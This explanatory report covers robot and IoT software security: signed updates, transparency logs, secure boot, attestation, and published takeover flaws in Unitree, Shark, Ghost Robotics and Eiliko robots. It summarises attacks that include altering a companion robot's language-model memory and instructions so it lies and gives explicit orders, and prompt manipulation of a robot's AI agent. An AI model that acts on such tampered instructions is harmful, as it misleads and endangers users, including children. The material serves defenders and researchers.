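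A public log makes it harder to send a hostile version to just a few victims. The maker enters the hash of every release in a public list that allows additions but no deletions, and devices refuse any update that is not in it. The list is arranged as a tree of hashes, so a device can use a short proof to check that an entry belongs to it without downloading the whole list. For a log of a million releases, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Outside observers also have to compare copies of the log, in case its operator shows different versions to different people.

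With such a log, the ShadowHammer attackers would have had to publish an entry that nobody at ASUS had made. ASUS could have noticed the entry within hours, but only if someone was monitoring the log. The log would not have blocked the installation, and a hash alone does not show what a program does. Python suggests a simpler version for PyPI, publishing a hash of the whole collection at intervals. After a break-in, administrators could use that hash to confirm that an old copy of the collection is genuine before restoring it.

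### When the signature method itself weakens

An attacker who can calculate a signing key may not need to steal it. In RSA, one of the oldest and most common signature methods, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Every device contains this public key, and anyone who can find the two primes from it can work out the signing key.

*Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026) reported that AI agents guided by human experts had found both weaknesses within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Keys of this length were already obsolete. TUF requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits, and the US standards institute NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. However, machines built before then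 may still be working in factories, and some makers kept old keys for much longer to stay compatible with old devices. If factoring in bulk becomes cheap, attackers could include even an obscure robot's key in a batch, although nobody would have spent the money to attack it alone.

A maker that still uses a 1024-bit signing key should replace it before an attacker can forge its signature. The maker can use the old key to sign an update that installs a longer public key and makes the device reject the old one. Once an attacker can forge the old signature, the device can't distinguish the maker's replacement key from the attacker's. If the public key is permanently fixed in the chip, no update can change it, so the owner has to isolate the device from networks or replace the hardware. Requiring signatures from several 1024-bit keys helps little, because they all have the same weakness.

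A large quantum computer would break RSA signatures, even with longer keys, as well as the elliptic-curve signatures that many newer devices use. NIST approved two quantum-resistant signature methods, LMS and XMSS, in 2020 and published standards for two more, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Under the US National Security Agency's timetable, all software and firmware in national security systems should have quantum-resistant signatures by 2030. A 2024 draft plan from NIST would end the use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by 2035.

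Post-quantum signatures can be hard to fit into small devices because of their size. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA needs 2,420 and the smallest version of SLH-DSA needs 7,856. The extra bytes matter little in a large firmware file but can be a problem for a motor controller with little memory. LMS and XMSS have smaller public keys and simple, well-understood mathematics, but the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. If a maker restores its signing system from a backup and loses track of which keys it has used, an attacker may be able to forge signatures. TUF allows any signature method, though a 2024 version of its specification described only RSA and elliptic-curve methods in detail. During the changeover, a maker can require both a conventional and a post-quantum signature on every update, so that an attacker would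 have to break both.

### The Yutong buses

All these measures protect the maker's keys from other people, but they don't protect an owner from the maker. In 2025 Ruter, the Oslo area's public transport authority, tested this risk at an underground site that blocked outside signals. It used two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

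Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The bus's cameras had no internet connection. Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong said it followed local laws and used vehicle data only for purposes such as maintenance. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

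A stop command hidden in a genuine Yutong update would pass every check, because Yutong is the authorised sender. The test did not depend on a flaw in a signature check. Any maker that can update its vehicles remotely, whatever its country, could hide such a command in an update, and Tesla used this ability to update remotely to fix its cars. The VDL bus avoids the risk, but its operator has to bring it in for every software repair.

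Ruter could disconnect the Yutong bus by removing its SIM card, since all its outside connections ran through one point, but this would also stop useful updates. Ruter therefore planned stricter requirements for future purchases, firewalls under local control, and a delay on incoming updates so that it could examine them first. An examination may miss code that activates only on a particular date or signal, but the delay would at least prevent a maker from changing the whole fleet at once without Ruter knowing.

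### Whether owners should authorise or refuse software

Makers have good reasons to want the final say. Many owners don't install security fixes when they have to do it themselves, and an unpatched robot can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. A maker may have tested the robot's brakes and sensors with one software version and can't vouch for others. If owners can install their own software, a thief or a dishonest employee with the owner's password may be able to as well.

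*Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for this last worry. The researchers examined the update process of 200 connected devices from 23 vendors and found five new vulnerabilities linked to customisation, such as custom scripts that a device checked less strictly than its main firmware. They also classified the publicly reported update vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2024 and attributed more than half to customisation. This does not show that customisable devices are less safe overall, because a count of reported flaws does not account for how many devices of each kind exist or how often they are attacked. The researchers want to keep customisation and check each added part properly.

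Owners bear the consequences when a maker's systems fail. ASUS and SolarWinds customers received hostile software because they trusted the official source. A maker can also go out of business, stop supporting a product or remove a feature that customers need. If the owner can't install anything without the maker's signature, they may then have a working robot with a known flaw and no legal or technical way to fix it.

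Much of the disagreement comes from treating the right to refuse software and the right to install it as one question, though they have opposite effects on security. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting the maker's key in a year and, because the owner is less careful, a 20% chance of getting the owner's. If an update needs both signatures, the chance that the thief can install something is 1%. If either signature is enough, it is 24%. Requiring the owner's signature as well as the maker's therefore adds protection even if the owner is careless, provided the two thefts are independent, while accepting the owner's signature alone adds some risk even if the owner is careful. Uptane could support requiring both, since it allows more than two repositories and can require signatures from all of them, and a fleet owner could run the third.

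The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, is meant to limit how much a veto can delay updates to many connected products. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, makers must turn them on by default but let users easily opt out or postpone them. The law does not give owners a general right to install their own software, and it excludes most road vehicles, which have separate rules.

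The case for a veto over updates seems strong for operators with technical staff, such as hospitals and bus companies, which could hold ordinary updates for a week and urgent ones for a few hours. Most households would probably approve everything or ignore the requests, so automatic updates with an opt-out suit them better. The right to install other software is harder to grant safely while the maker still supports the machine. One reasonable compromise is to allow installation only by someone physically at the machine, and to have the process erase stored passwords and clearly show that the machine no longer runs the maker's software. This would prevent remote attackers from using that route while still letting owners install other software if their supplier closed down.

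## Secure boot and remote attestation

A robot that checks every update can still end up running the wrong software. Someone with physical access can write to its storage directly, and a flaw in a running program may let an intruder replace files without using the updater. Secure boot addresses part of this problem by making each stage of start-up verify the next before running it, so the robot repeats the signature check every time it starts. In remote attestation, the robot sends a signed report of the software it is running to another computer, which checks the report.

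Secure boot and remote attestation both depend on a root of trust, the small part of a device, usually in hardware, that every other check relies on. No other part of the device checks the root of trust, so a mistake in it undermines everything that depends on it.

### From power-on to the driving program

When a warehouse robot starts, its main processor first runs a short program in read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip. The manufacturer put the program there during production, and nobody can change it afterwards. This ROM code needs a way to recognise the maker's public key. Chips often hold only a hash of the key, in fuses, which are tiny links that the maker can blow once and never restore. The full key arrives with the firmware, and the ROM code compares the key's hash with the one in the fuses. A typical chain then continues as follows:

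1. The ROM code verifies the bootloader's signature and runs it.
2. The bootloader verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, and runs that.
3. The kernel verifies the robot's other programs, including the one that drives it.
4. The driving program loads its model weights, maps and settings.

On ordinary Linux computers, verification often stops at the kernel, so extending the chain to step 4 takes extra work. If a check fails, the device stops booting or starts a recovery program.

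Fuses can also prevent rollback to older firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into datacenter processors, uses fuses to store a minimum firmware version as well as the hash of the maker's key. Each increase blows another fuse, so the minimum can never go down.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that ships in Chromebooks, divides authority over the boot stages between the chip's creator and its owner. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ROM accepts the first changeable stage only if the creator has signed it. That stage then verifies the owner's firmware and limits its access to the most sensitive parts of the chip. The device can also be transferred to a new owner's keys. A robot built this way could run its owner's software and still keep the lower-level checks.

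An attacker with physical access to the chip can try to make it skip a check, for example by briefly disturbing its power supply. In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used this method to get past the boot protection of a Tesla's entertainment computer. To resist such attacks, OpenTitan's code repeats important comparisons. It also represents "true" and "false" by two numbers that differ in eight binary digits, instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped digit can't turn a refusal into an approval.

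### Recording what ran

Measured boot keeps a record instead of refusing anything. Each stage computes the hash of the next stage, stores it in a protected place and then runs that stage, whatever the hash is. Many PCs use a separate chip for this, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM. Software can add a measurement to one of the chip's registers but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. If R is the register's current value and h is the hash of the next stage, the chip computes

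new R = H(R followed by h).

The register's final value depends on every boot stage and on their order. An altered kernel cannot practically conceal the change by adding measurements until the register shows the approved value, because it would have to find an input that produces one particular hash. Only a restart clears the register, and the boot process then adds the kernel's hash again before the kernel runs.

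Small controllers may have no room for a TPM, but they can use a lighter method called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). Each chip contains a unique secret, and at start-up the hardware combines it with the hash of the first firmware stage to produce a new secret. The hardware then makes the original secret unreadable until the next restart. Each stage derives a secret for the next in the same way, and the device makes its signing keys from these secrets. Altered firmware gets different secrets, so it cannot sign as the approved version.

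Secure boot and measured boot suit different situations. Secure boot would stop a robot with an altered kernel from starting, even if the network is down. But it accepts any validly signed version that rollback protection doesn't exclude, and it doesn't report which version is running. Measured boot records enough to distinguish version 14 from version 15, but a person or another system has to act on the difference. On its own, it would let the altered robot drive. A robot that moves heavy loads near people probably needs both.

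### One attestation exchange

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, give names to the parties in an attestation. The document is an advisory one from the IETF and does not prescribe a particular chip or message format. In a warehouse, the roles could be divided like this:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who has it here | Task |
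|---|---|---|
| Attester | The robot | Reports its measurements |
| Endorser | The chipmaker | Vouches for the key that signs the report |
| Reference value provider | The robot's maker | Supplies the hashes of approved software |
| Verifier | A server that the operator runs | Compares the report with those hashes |
| Relying party | The fleet manager | Decides whether to give the robot work |

The verifier sends the robot a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The robot's root of trust signs the nonce together with the register's value, using a key that the robot's ordinary software cannot read. The robot returns the signed report and a log that lists each measurement separately.

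The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the signature comes from a key the chipmaker has vouched for. It then recomputes the register's value from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is complete, and the verifier can compare each entry with the approved hashes. With 12 separately updated parts and three approved versions of each, the verifier needs a list of only 36 hashes, instead of the 3^12, or 531,441, acceptable final values it would need without the log.

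Finally, the verifier sends its result to the fleet manager, which applies the operator's policy. The fleet manager might assign the full range of tasks to a robot whose measurements all match, send one with an outdated map program to its charger for an update, and withhold orders from one with an unknown kernel.

The nonce prevents a tampered robot from sending an old report it has saved. The robot could still forward the nonce to an unaltered robot and return that robot's answer. To prevent this, the operator has to know which key belongs to which robot, and the fleet manager should send orders to a robot only over a connection tied to that robot's key.

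Robots don't always have a good connection to the verifier, but they can use the "passport" arrangement described in RFC 9334, in which a device obtains a result in advance and shows it to whoever needs it. A delivery robot could show its result to a hospital lift, for example. The result would be older than one obtained on the spot, so the lift should accept it only for a limited time.

A robot could also require attestation from its fleet manager before accepting commands. RFC 9334 describes a similar use for protecting dangerous equipment, such as a chemical plant, which would accept commands only from computers that have attested successfully.

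### Weights, maps and settings

CHIPS Alliance specifies that the chain of trust should cover configuration as well as changeable code. Datacenter chips have fairly few settings, but a robot has gigabytes of weights and a different map for every building. If either is altered, an approved driving program will do the wrong thing.

Attestation covers the weights only if the program that loads them, or the kernel beneath it, hashes them before use and adds the result to the register. The program that does the hashing must itself have been verified or measured, since a tampered loader could report the approved hash and load something else. It must also use the copy it hashed, because if it reads the file from storage again, an attacker may be able to swap the contents between the two reads.

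A model with 3 billion two-byte weights takes up 6 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 1 gigabyte per second can check in 6 seconds. Alternatively, the maker can divide the file into about 1.5 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, arrange their hashes in a tree, and sign only the hash at the top. Each block can hold 128 hashes, so three levels are enough. The robot can then check each block of the file as it reads it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the robot has no weights to measure, and those servers would need to attest separately.

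Settings are harder to verify because they legitimately vary between robots. A maker can list one approved hash for a model but cannot know the correct map of each customer's warehouse. The operator would have to act as a second reference value provider and approve its own maps and user accounts. Other data, such as a robot's record of where it last saw obstacles, changes too often for a list of approved hashes, but a program can at least check it against fixed limits. The attestation report should also include whether debugging access is open, because approved software offers little assurance if anyone can rewrite the robot's storage.

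Much of the administrative work remains unfinished. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a draft that adds detail on reference values and endorsements, which were outside the working group's remit when it wrote RFC 9334. A device may also fail to measure something its designers thought it measured. *TPMSpy* (2026) looks for such gaps by tracing how a computer uses its TPM.

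### Failures at the base

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes ten weaknesses in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities and hobbyists often buy. Several concern its wireless setup and cloud accounts, but the one that matters most for secure boot is in the main computer's storage. Anyone who connected to the robot over USB could read all of the storage without a password, including the bootloader and operating system, and could also write to it. The researchers found no secure boot to reject a modified system. Such a system would survive restarts and run at a lower level than every protection in the app and the cloud.

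An attacker needs physical access to the robot, so the danger is smaller for a machine in a locked laboratory than for one that is rented or bought second-hand. Huang and colleagues point out that a legitimate owner has no way to verify the robot's software, which makes tampering hard to rule out afterwards. The Go2 also has no hardware-backed identity, so it couldn't prove to a verifier which robot it was. Open storage makes a research robot easier to modify, but a maker can allow modifications and still have the root of trust record them.

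PKfail, a vulnerability that the security company Binarly made public in July 2024, affected devices that did have secure boot. PCs and many industrial computers start with UEFI firmware, whose secure boot has a master key called the platform key. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8105*, anyone who has the private part of this key can change the lists of accepted and forbidden software. The firmware supplier American Megatrends had given device makers a test key as an example, and SecurityWeek reported that several major manufacturers shipped devices without replacing it.

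The private part of one test key had leaked on GitHub. An attacker with that key and sufficient access to an affected computer could approve their own start-up code, and secure boot would accept it. The number of known affected models rose from about 513 to 972 within months. Researchers found test keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines as well as laptops. Owners of these machines would have seen secure boot switched on and working. CERT/CC advised installing new firmware from the vendor and listed a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys.

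That repair was possible because the platform key sits in rewritable storage. A leaked key is a much worse problem when its hash is in fuses, which can't be rewritten. Keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which protects an earlier stage of start-up, have also leaked, and the affected machines will accept firmware signed with them for the life of the hardware.

Caliptra had a different fault, in the ROM code itself. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), published in August, describes how an attacker could change firmware after the ROM code had verified it and before the chip loaded it. The code did not check that the firmware was in the memory area set aside for updates. The chip would then run the altered version while its attestation reports still gave the hash of the approved one, so a verifier would see nothing wrong.

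The attacker first had to take over a neighbouring controller on the same chip, and the Caliptra project rated the flaw as medium severity, 5.6 out of 10. It affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. A chipmaker can correct the design before production, but no update can replace the ROM in a finished chip. An operator with affected chips would have to protect the neighbouring controller more carefully or set its verifier to reject those ROM versions. In June 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar flaw that exposes Apple's A12 and A13 chips to someone with physical access and a USB connection.

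More faults of this kind probably exist. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust designs for flaws. The maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project, OpenPRoT, confirmed that 64 of its findings were previously unknown and relevant to security. Some of the 64 may be the same flaw found in different runs, and some are missing extra safeguards, whose absence an attacker could exploit only with further access. The researchers also tested the system on publicly known flaws. Agents using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found the August flaw in Caliptra but wrongly dismissed it during review, while agents using the stronger Gemini 4 Argon reported it. These results don't show that open designs are worse than secret ones, which are harder for outsiders to examine.

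### What a correct report leaves open

Approved software may still have a flaw, even if the root of trust works perfectly and every measurement matches. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (Khandelwal, December 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most hardware makers base their UEFI firmware. The flaw was in the part that lets a computer start over a network. An attacker who could reach a machine during a network start could run code before the operating system loaded. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while secure boot was on.

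The vulnerable firmware had a valid signature, and its hash would have been on any list of approved hashes. Measured boot might not have exposed the attack, since an intruder who controls the firmware can submit false measurements of everything that starts later. The maintainers have corrected the code, but hardware makers were still releasing their own updates, model by model, in December. Attestation will keep approving vulnerable machines until an operator removes the old firmware's hash from the verifier's list.

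A sabotaged release, like the one SolarWinds signed, also passes. The maker would list its hash as approved along with all the others.

Another limit is that the measurements describe each program at the moment it loaded, so requesting them more often is of limited help. A robot that last restarted 30 days ago will answer today's challenge with a new signature on 30-day-old measurements. If someone altered the driving program in memory yesterday, the report would look the same. Some systems also measure files that programs open later, and hardware can block changes to code in memory. Restarting the robot each night removes changes that exist only in memory, but an attacker who still has access can make them again.

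Attestation also does not cover the inputs the software receives. A robot that passes attestation may still follow a misleading sign or a false order from someone with the fleet manager's password. Attestation is also limited to the computers included in it. On the MiR100, measuring the main computer would not have revealed a changed program on the separate safety controller. OpenPRoT takes a broader approach in servers, where a security chip verifies the firmware of other components before letting them start. A similar chip could check the motor and safety controllers in a robot.

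Attackers can also forge reports if the hardware that signs them has a flaw. In 2026, Uko reported in Tom's Hardware that a flaw in AMD server processors let a malicious cloud provider read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and that AMD had issued patches. A robot's owner who relies on attestation from a cloud-hosted model would be exposed to flaws like this one.

Attestation gives an owner little protection from the maker if the maker both supplies the approved hashes and runs the verifier, because the owner then learns only what the maker chooses to pass on. An independently run verifier protects the owner much better. A bus company, for example, could record the hashes of the version it had tested and treat any other version as unapproved, even one signed by the maker. It would then notice an unannounced change after the next restart, though it still wouldn't know whether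 the tested version contained a hidden stop command.

### Use in commercial robots

There is little public evidence of how many commercial robots use secure boot, and even less of any using attestation. The Go2 study covers only one model. Feng and colleagues write that the embodied AI industry concentrates on the accuracy and cost of its algorithms and often adds security as an afterthought. Their description fits the Go2, but it is not a survey of products. Makers that advertise signed updates, such as MiR, may or may not also check the software's signature at start-up.

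The parts needed for secure boot and remote attestation are available. Nvidia's Jetson computers, which many robot makers use, support secure boot, but a maker has to burn its own key into the fuses to turn it on. Caliptra is meant for datacenter processors, so having it in a server doesn't help verify the robot at the other end of the connection. No robot maker appears to have published an account of a fleet in which robots must pass attestation before they are given work.

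European law may make some of this information easier to get. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires machines to identify the installed software they need to operate safely and to keep this information easily accessible. Machines must also collect evidence of changes to that software. The regulation does not require a report signed by a root of trust, so a machine that has been tampered with could still report its software falsely.

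## Wireless setup, cloud accounts and control links on robots

Update checks, secure boot and attestation concern the software stored on a robot. While running, a robot also accepts commands from phone apps, cloud services and handheld controllers. An attacker who can send those commands may gain full control without getting past the update check.

Unitree's robots had weaknesses in both their firmware updates and their Bluetooth connection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a weakness in the encryption that protects the updates. An attacker could obtain the key material, alter an update and have the robots trust it. When INCIBE published the entry in February 2026, nobody had publicly shown how to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. But an attacker didn't need an altered update to take over a robot, because researchers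 had already done so through Bluetooth in 2025.

Before obeying a command, a robot should check who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to give it that command (authorisation). Some of the robots described below accepted commands from anyone in range. In other cases, the maker's cloud service correctly identified a customer or device but then let them control other people's machines.

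### Joining a robot to the owner's Wi-Fi

A new robot usually has no keyboard, so the owner's phone connects to it over Bluetooth and sends the name and password of the Wi-Fi network. This step is hard to secure because the robot has no record of its owner yet. A maker can ask the owner to press a button on the robot or scan a code printed on it, which a stranger across the street cannot do. After that, the robot should accept new network details only from the owner's phone or account. It should also treat the details as text and never run any part of them as a command.

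A flaw in wireless setup let attackers take over four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the flaw, known as UniPwn, on September 20, 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots encrypted their setup messages, but the keys were built into the firmware and Makris had made them public in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user and hide commands in the network details, which the robot would then run with full control of its computer. The four models share firmware (NVD, 2025), so the flaw affected them all.

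Makris and Finisterre released a demonstration that only restarted the robot. Makris warned that a real attacker could hide a program in the start-up routine, copy data out and block new firmware without the owner knowing. The maker could then no longer repair the robot through normal updates. Secure boot might catch the hidden program at the next restart, but only if its checks covered the files the attacker had changed.

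The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2, but they did not respond.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another takeover that began over Bluetooth, which he called UniBLEed. It affected the G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. This time an attacker needed the robot's own key, which was an improvement on keys that anyone could look up, but the robot still accepted the opening setup messages from any nearby device without Bluetooth pairing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical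 function. Laflamme got the robot's key from Unitree, and a programming error in the Wi-Fi setup code then gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

### Accounts that reach other people's robots

A cloud service needs to record which account owns each robot and check that record on every request. It also has to update the record when a robot changes owners, or the previous owner will keep control.

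Unitree's service skipped this check when handling requests for a robot's key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the service accepted any valid Unitree account, whether or not that account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, which would still work unless Unitree also changed the key or fixed the robot's own software.

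The software fix is harder to confirm. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Unitree's firmware 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. The vulnerability record *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (HOL, 2026), last checked against its sources in October, still listed no fix and did not mark the flaw as one attackers were known to have used. Unitree handled this report better than the one in 2025. Laflamme received $6,700 in bug bounties and praised the speed of the company's response.

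Shark's robot vacuums had a similar fault, although their authentication worked. Each vacuum held a digital certificate, a signed file that identified it to its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificates carried far too many permissions. With a certificate taken from one vacuum, he could send commands to others in the same AWS region. He bought two vacuums and used the first to gain remote control of the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

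Shark avoided Philips's mistake with its bulbs by giving each vacuum its own certificate, but the certificates' broad permissions cancelled much of the benefit. A certificate should only let a vacuum report its own state and receive its own commands. SharkNinja, the maker, said it had "completely addressed" the problem, and tokay0 recorded it as fixed on July 20, 2026. The company made the fix in its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install.

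Energize Lab sells Eiliko, a small companion robot that converses using a large language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal showed that an outsider could read customers' conversations and change how a robot behaved. A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, during which the robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had a full transcript within minutes of the conversation.

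Azdoufal then altered the memory of the reporter's robot and how its language model responded. The robot began addressing the reporter as Martha, said that a car crash had killed the reporter's parents, and kept insisting that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit orders. More than 31,000 of the exposed profiles belonged to children.

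This is close to silent repurposing, although the altered answers were too strange to go unnoticed for long. A subtler change, such as recommending a particular product, could have lasted much longer. Checking the robot's firmware would probably not have revealed either change, since memories and a language model's instructions are data, often stored on the maker's servers. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so owners had no public account from the company of what it had fixed.

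### Commands on the robot's own network

Operators often steer a robot over a local network, which works without an internet connection. Each controller should have to log in, so that access to the network alone is not enough to take control, and the robot should alert the operator if a second controller connects. The connection also needs protection against an attacker who intercepts messages between the controller and the robot and changes or blocks them.

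Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, lacked these protections in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. INCIBE published an advisory on three flaws that Spanish researchers had found. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, then watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors or trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could also join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker between the operator and the robot could cut the operator off and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no solution, and none had appeared by early December 2026.

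An intruder first has to get onto the robot's Wi-Fi, so that network's password may be the only barrier. The most worrying flaw for an owner seems to be that a second controller can connect unnoticed, because the robot could keep patrolling normally while a stranger watches through its cameras.

Laflamme's second G1 EDU flaw was also reachable over the local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a service that passed commands from the network to the robot's internal systems without requiring a login. Combined with two other weaknesses, it gave an attacker full control of the robot. Unitree's July cloud fix does not close this route, so owners depend on new firmware that outsiders have not verified.

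Makers have had years of warning about this kind of weakness. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) concerns widely known default logins on the control dashboard of MiR's warehouse robots. Fixing one link is not enough. At a December 2025 congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented flaws in the Bluetooth, long-range radio, web and cloud connections of Unitree's robots. They also manipulated the robots' AI agent through its prompts.

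### Machines tested and machines only counted

Reports of robot flaws often lead with the size of a fleet, while the experiment behind them involved one or two machines.

| Case | What researchers tested | What they inferred or only observed | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | A takeover, with a public demonstration that restarts a robot | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots with the shared firmware | Unitree announced most fixes in September 2025 |
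| UniBLEed | Spread between two G1 robots in one room | Other G1 EDU robots with firmware up to 1.5.2 | Cloud check added in July 2026; firmware fix unverified |
| Shark | Control of one vacuum using another's certificate | About 674,000 vacuums seen on the network | Fixed in the cloud in July 2026 |
| Vision 60 | Three flaws in the controller software; number of robots not given | Other robots used with app version 5.5.0 | None reported |
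| Energize Lab | Changes to one reporter's robot | About 68,000 robots | Company would not answer questions |

The Shark figure comes from 24 hours of watching one AWS region, during which tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of them produced a reply linked to the command feature. He did not take control of those vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals did. The figure is an indication of how many vacuums a criminal might have reached before the repair, if the others had the same weakness as his.

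In the Energize Lab case, the evidence for a loss of privacy was much stronger than the evidence for a possible mass takeover. Azdoufal had access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet. His claim that an attacker could change every robot at once is plausible, but he changed only the reporter's robot. Testing the claim on the fleet would have sent false and frightening messages to thousands of children.

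There is even less evidence that infections spread from robot to robot. Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", predicting that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Laflamme tested spread, but only between his two robots. None of these accounts reports an infection passing between robots in ordinary use.

UniPwn would have been harder to contain than UniBLEed. It relied on built-in keys, so an infected robot would already have had everything it needed to attack the next one. In the UniBLEed demonstration, each new target required another key from Unitree's cloud service. The Hacker News reported that Unitree broke that exact demonstration when it began checking ownership, which it could do without having to reach any robots. Giving every robot its own key therefore lets a maker interrupt an outbreak centrally, but only if the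 cloud service protects the keys. It also makes owners more dependent on the maker's servers.

### The database of robot flaws

The cases above are the ones that attracted press attention, so they may not be typical. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws. It collects published reports about robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the results of its first analysis, which used data up to November 16:

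| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, without touching the machine | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

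Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably required the attacker to already have a foothold on the machine, such as an ordinary user account or a malicious program.

The 79.1% figure covers the whole sample, in which only 255 records concern robots. More than three-quarters of the records concern something else, including AI software that normally runs on a network anyway. The 65.5% figure is more informative about robots. It excludes robot flaws that require a login or a position nearby, so an attacker can use at least 65.5% of the robot flaws without touching the robot.

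These percentages cover only published flaws, which are not a random sample of the flaws in robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its machines are affordable and easy to buy. An expensive hospital robot that no outsider has examined may have no entries in the database. The database also counts a flaw in ten prototypes the same as one in half a million vacuums, and it does not measure how often anyone attacks either.

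The figure for fixes is a minimum, because a missing confirmation does not prove that a flaw is still open. For UniBLEed, a repair reportedly exists, but a public record listed none weeks later. The database lists confirmed fixes for 90% of the AI software flaws. Part of the difference from robots may reflect better record-keeping, since open software projects usually publish each change, while a robot maker may change its cloud service without announcing it. Still, an owner who cannot find out whether a flaw has been fixed has to treat the robot as vulnerable.

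The group built the database with help from VicOne, a Tokyo company that sells security services to vehicle and robot makers. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 also organise the group's hacking village, according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests. According to The Robot Report, VicOne helps makers and operators find cyber risks and protect systems in use, so it benefits if buyers worry about robot security. That interest matters most for the safety figure, which rests on the group's own judgment, and less for the others, which outsiders can compare with the public records.

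### An AI tool and three consumer robots

AI tools may now add to such records much faster. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used CAI, an open-source AI agent, to examine three consumer robots. They gave it only each product's name, with no technical documents or earlier research. The agent looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working demonstrations. Human operators guided the work and intervened when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems.

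| Robot | Flaws | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | The whole fleet shared one set of cloud credentials; 267 connected mowers were visible |
| Hypershell X, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk | 12 | Accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range; firmware updates had no signature |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Accepted movement commands from anyone in range; did not verify firmware signatures |

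Two of these robots did not properly verify their updates. Hypershell's updates carried only a checksum, a short number used to detect accidental damage, which an attacker can recalculate after altering the file.

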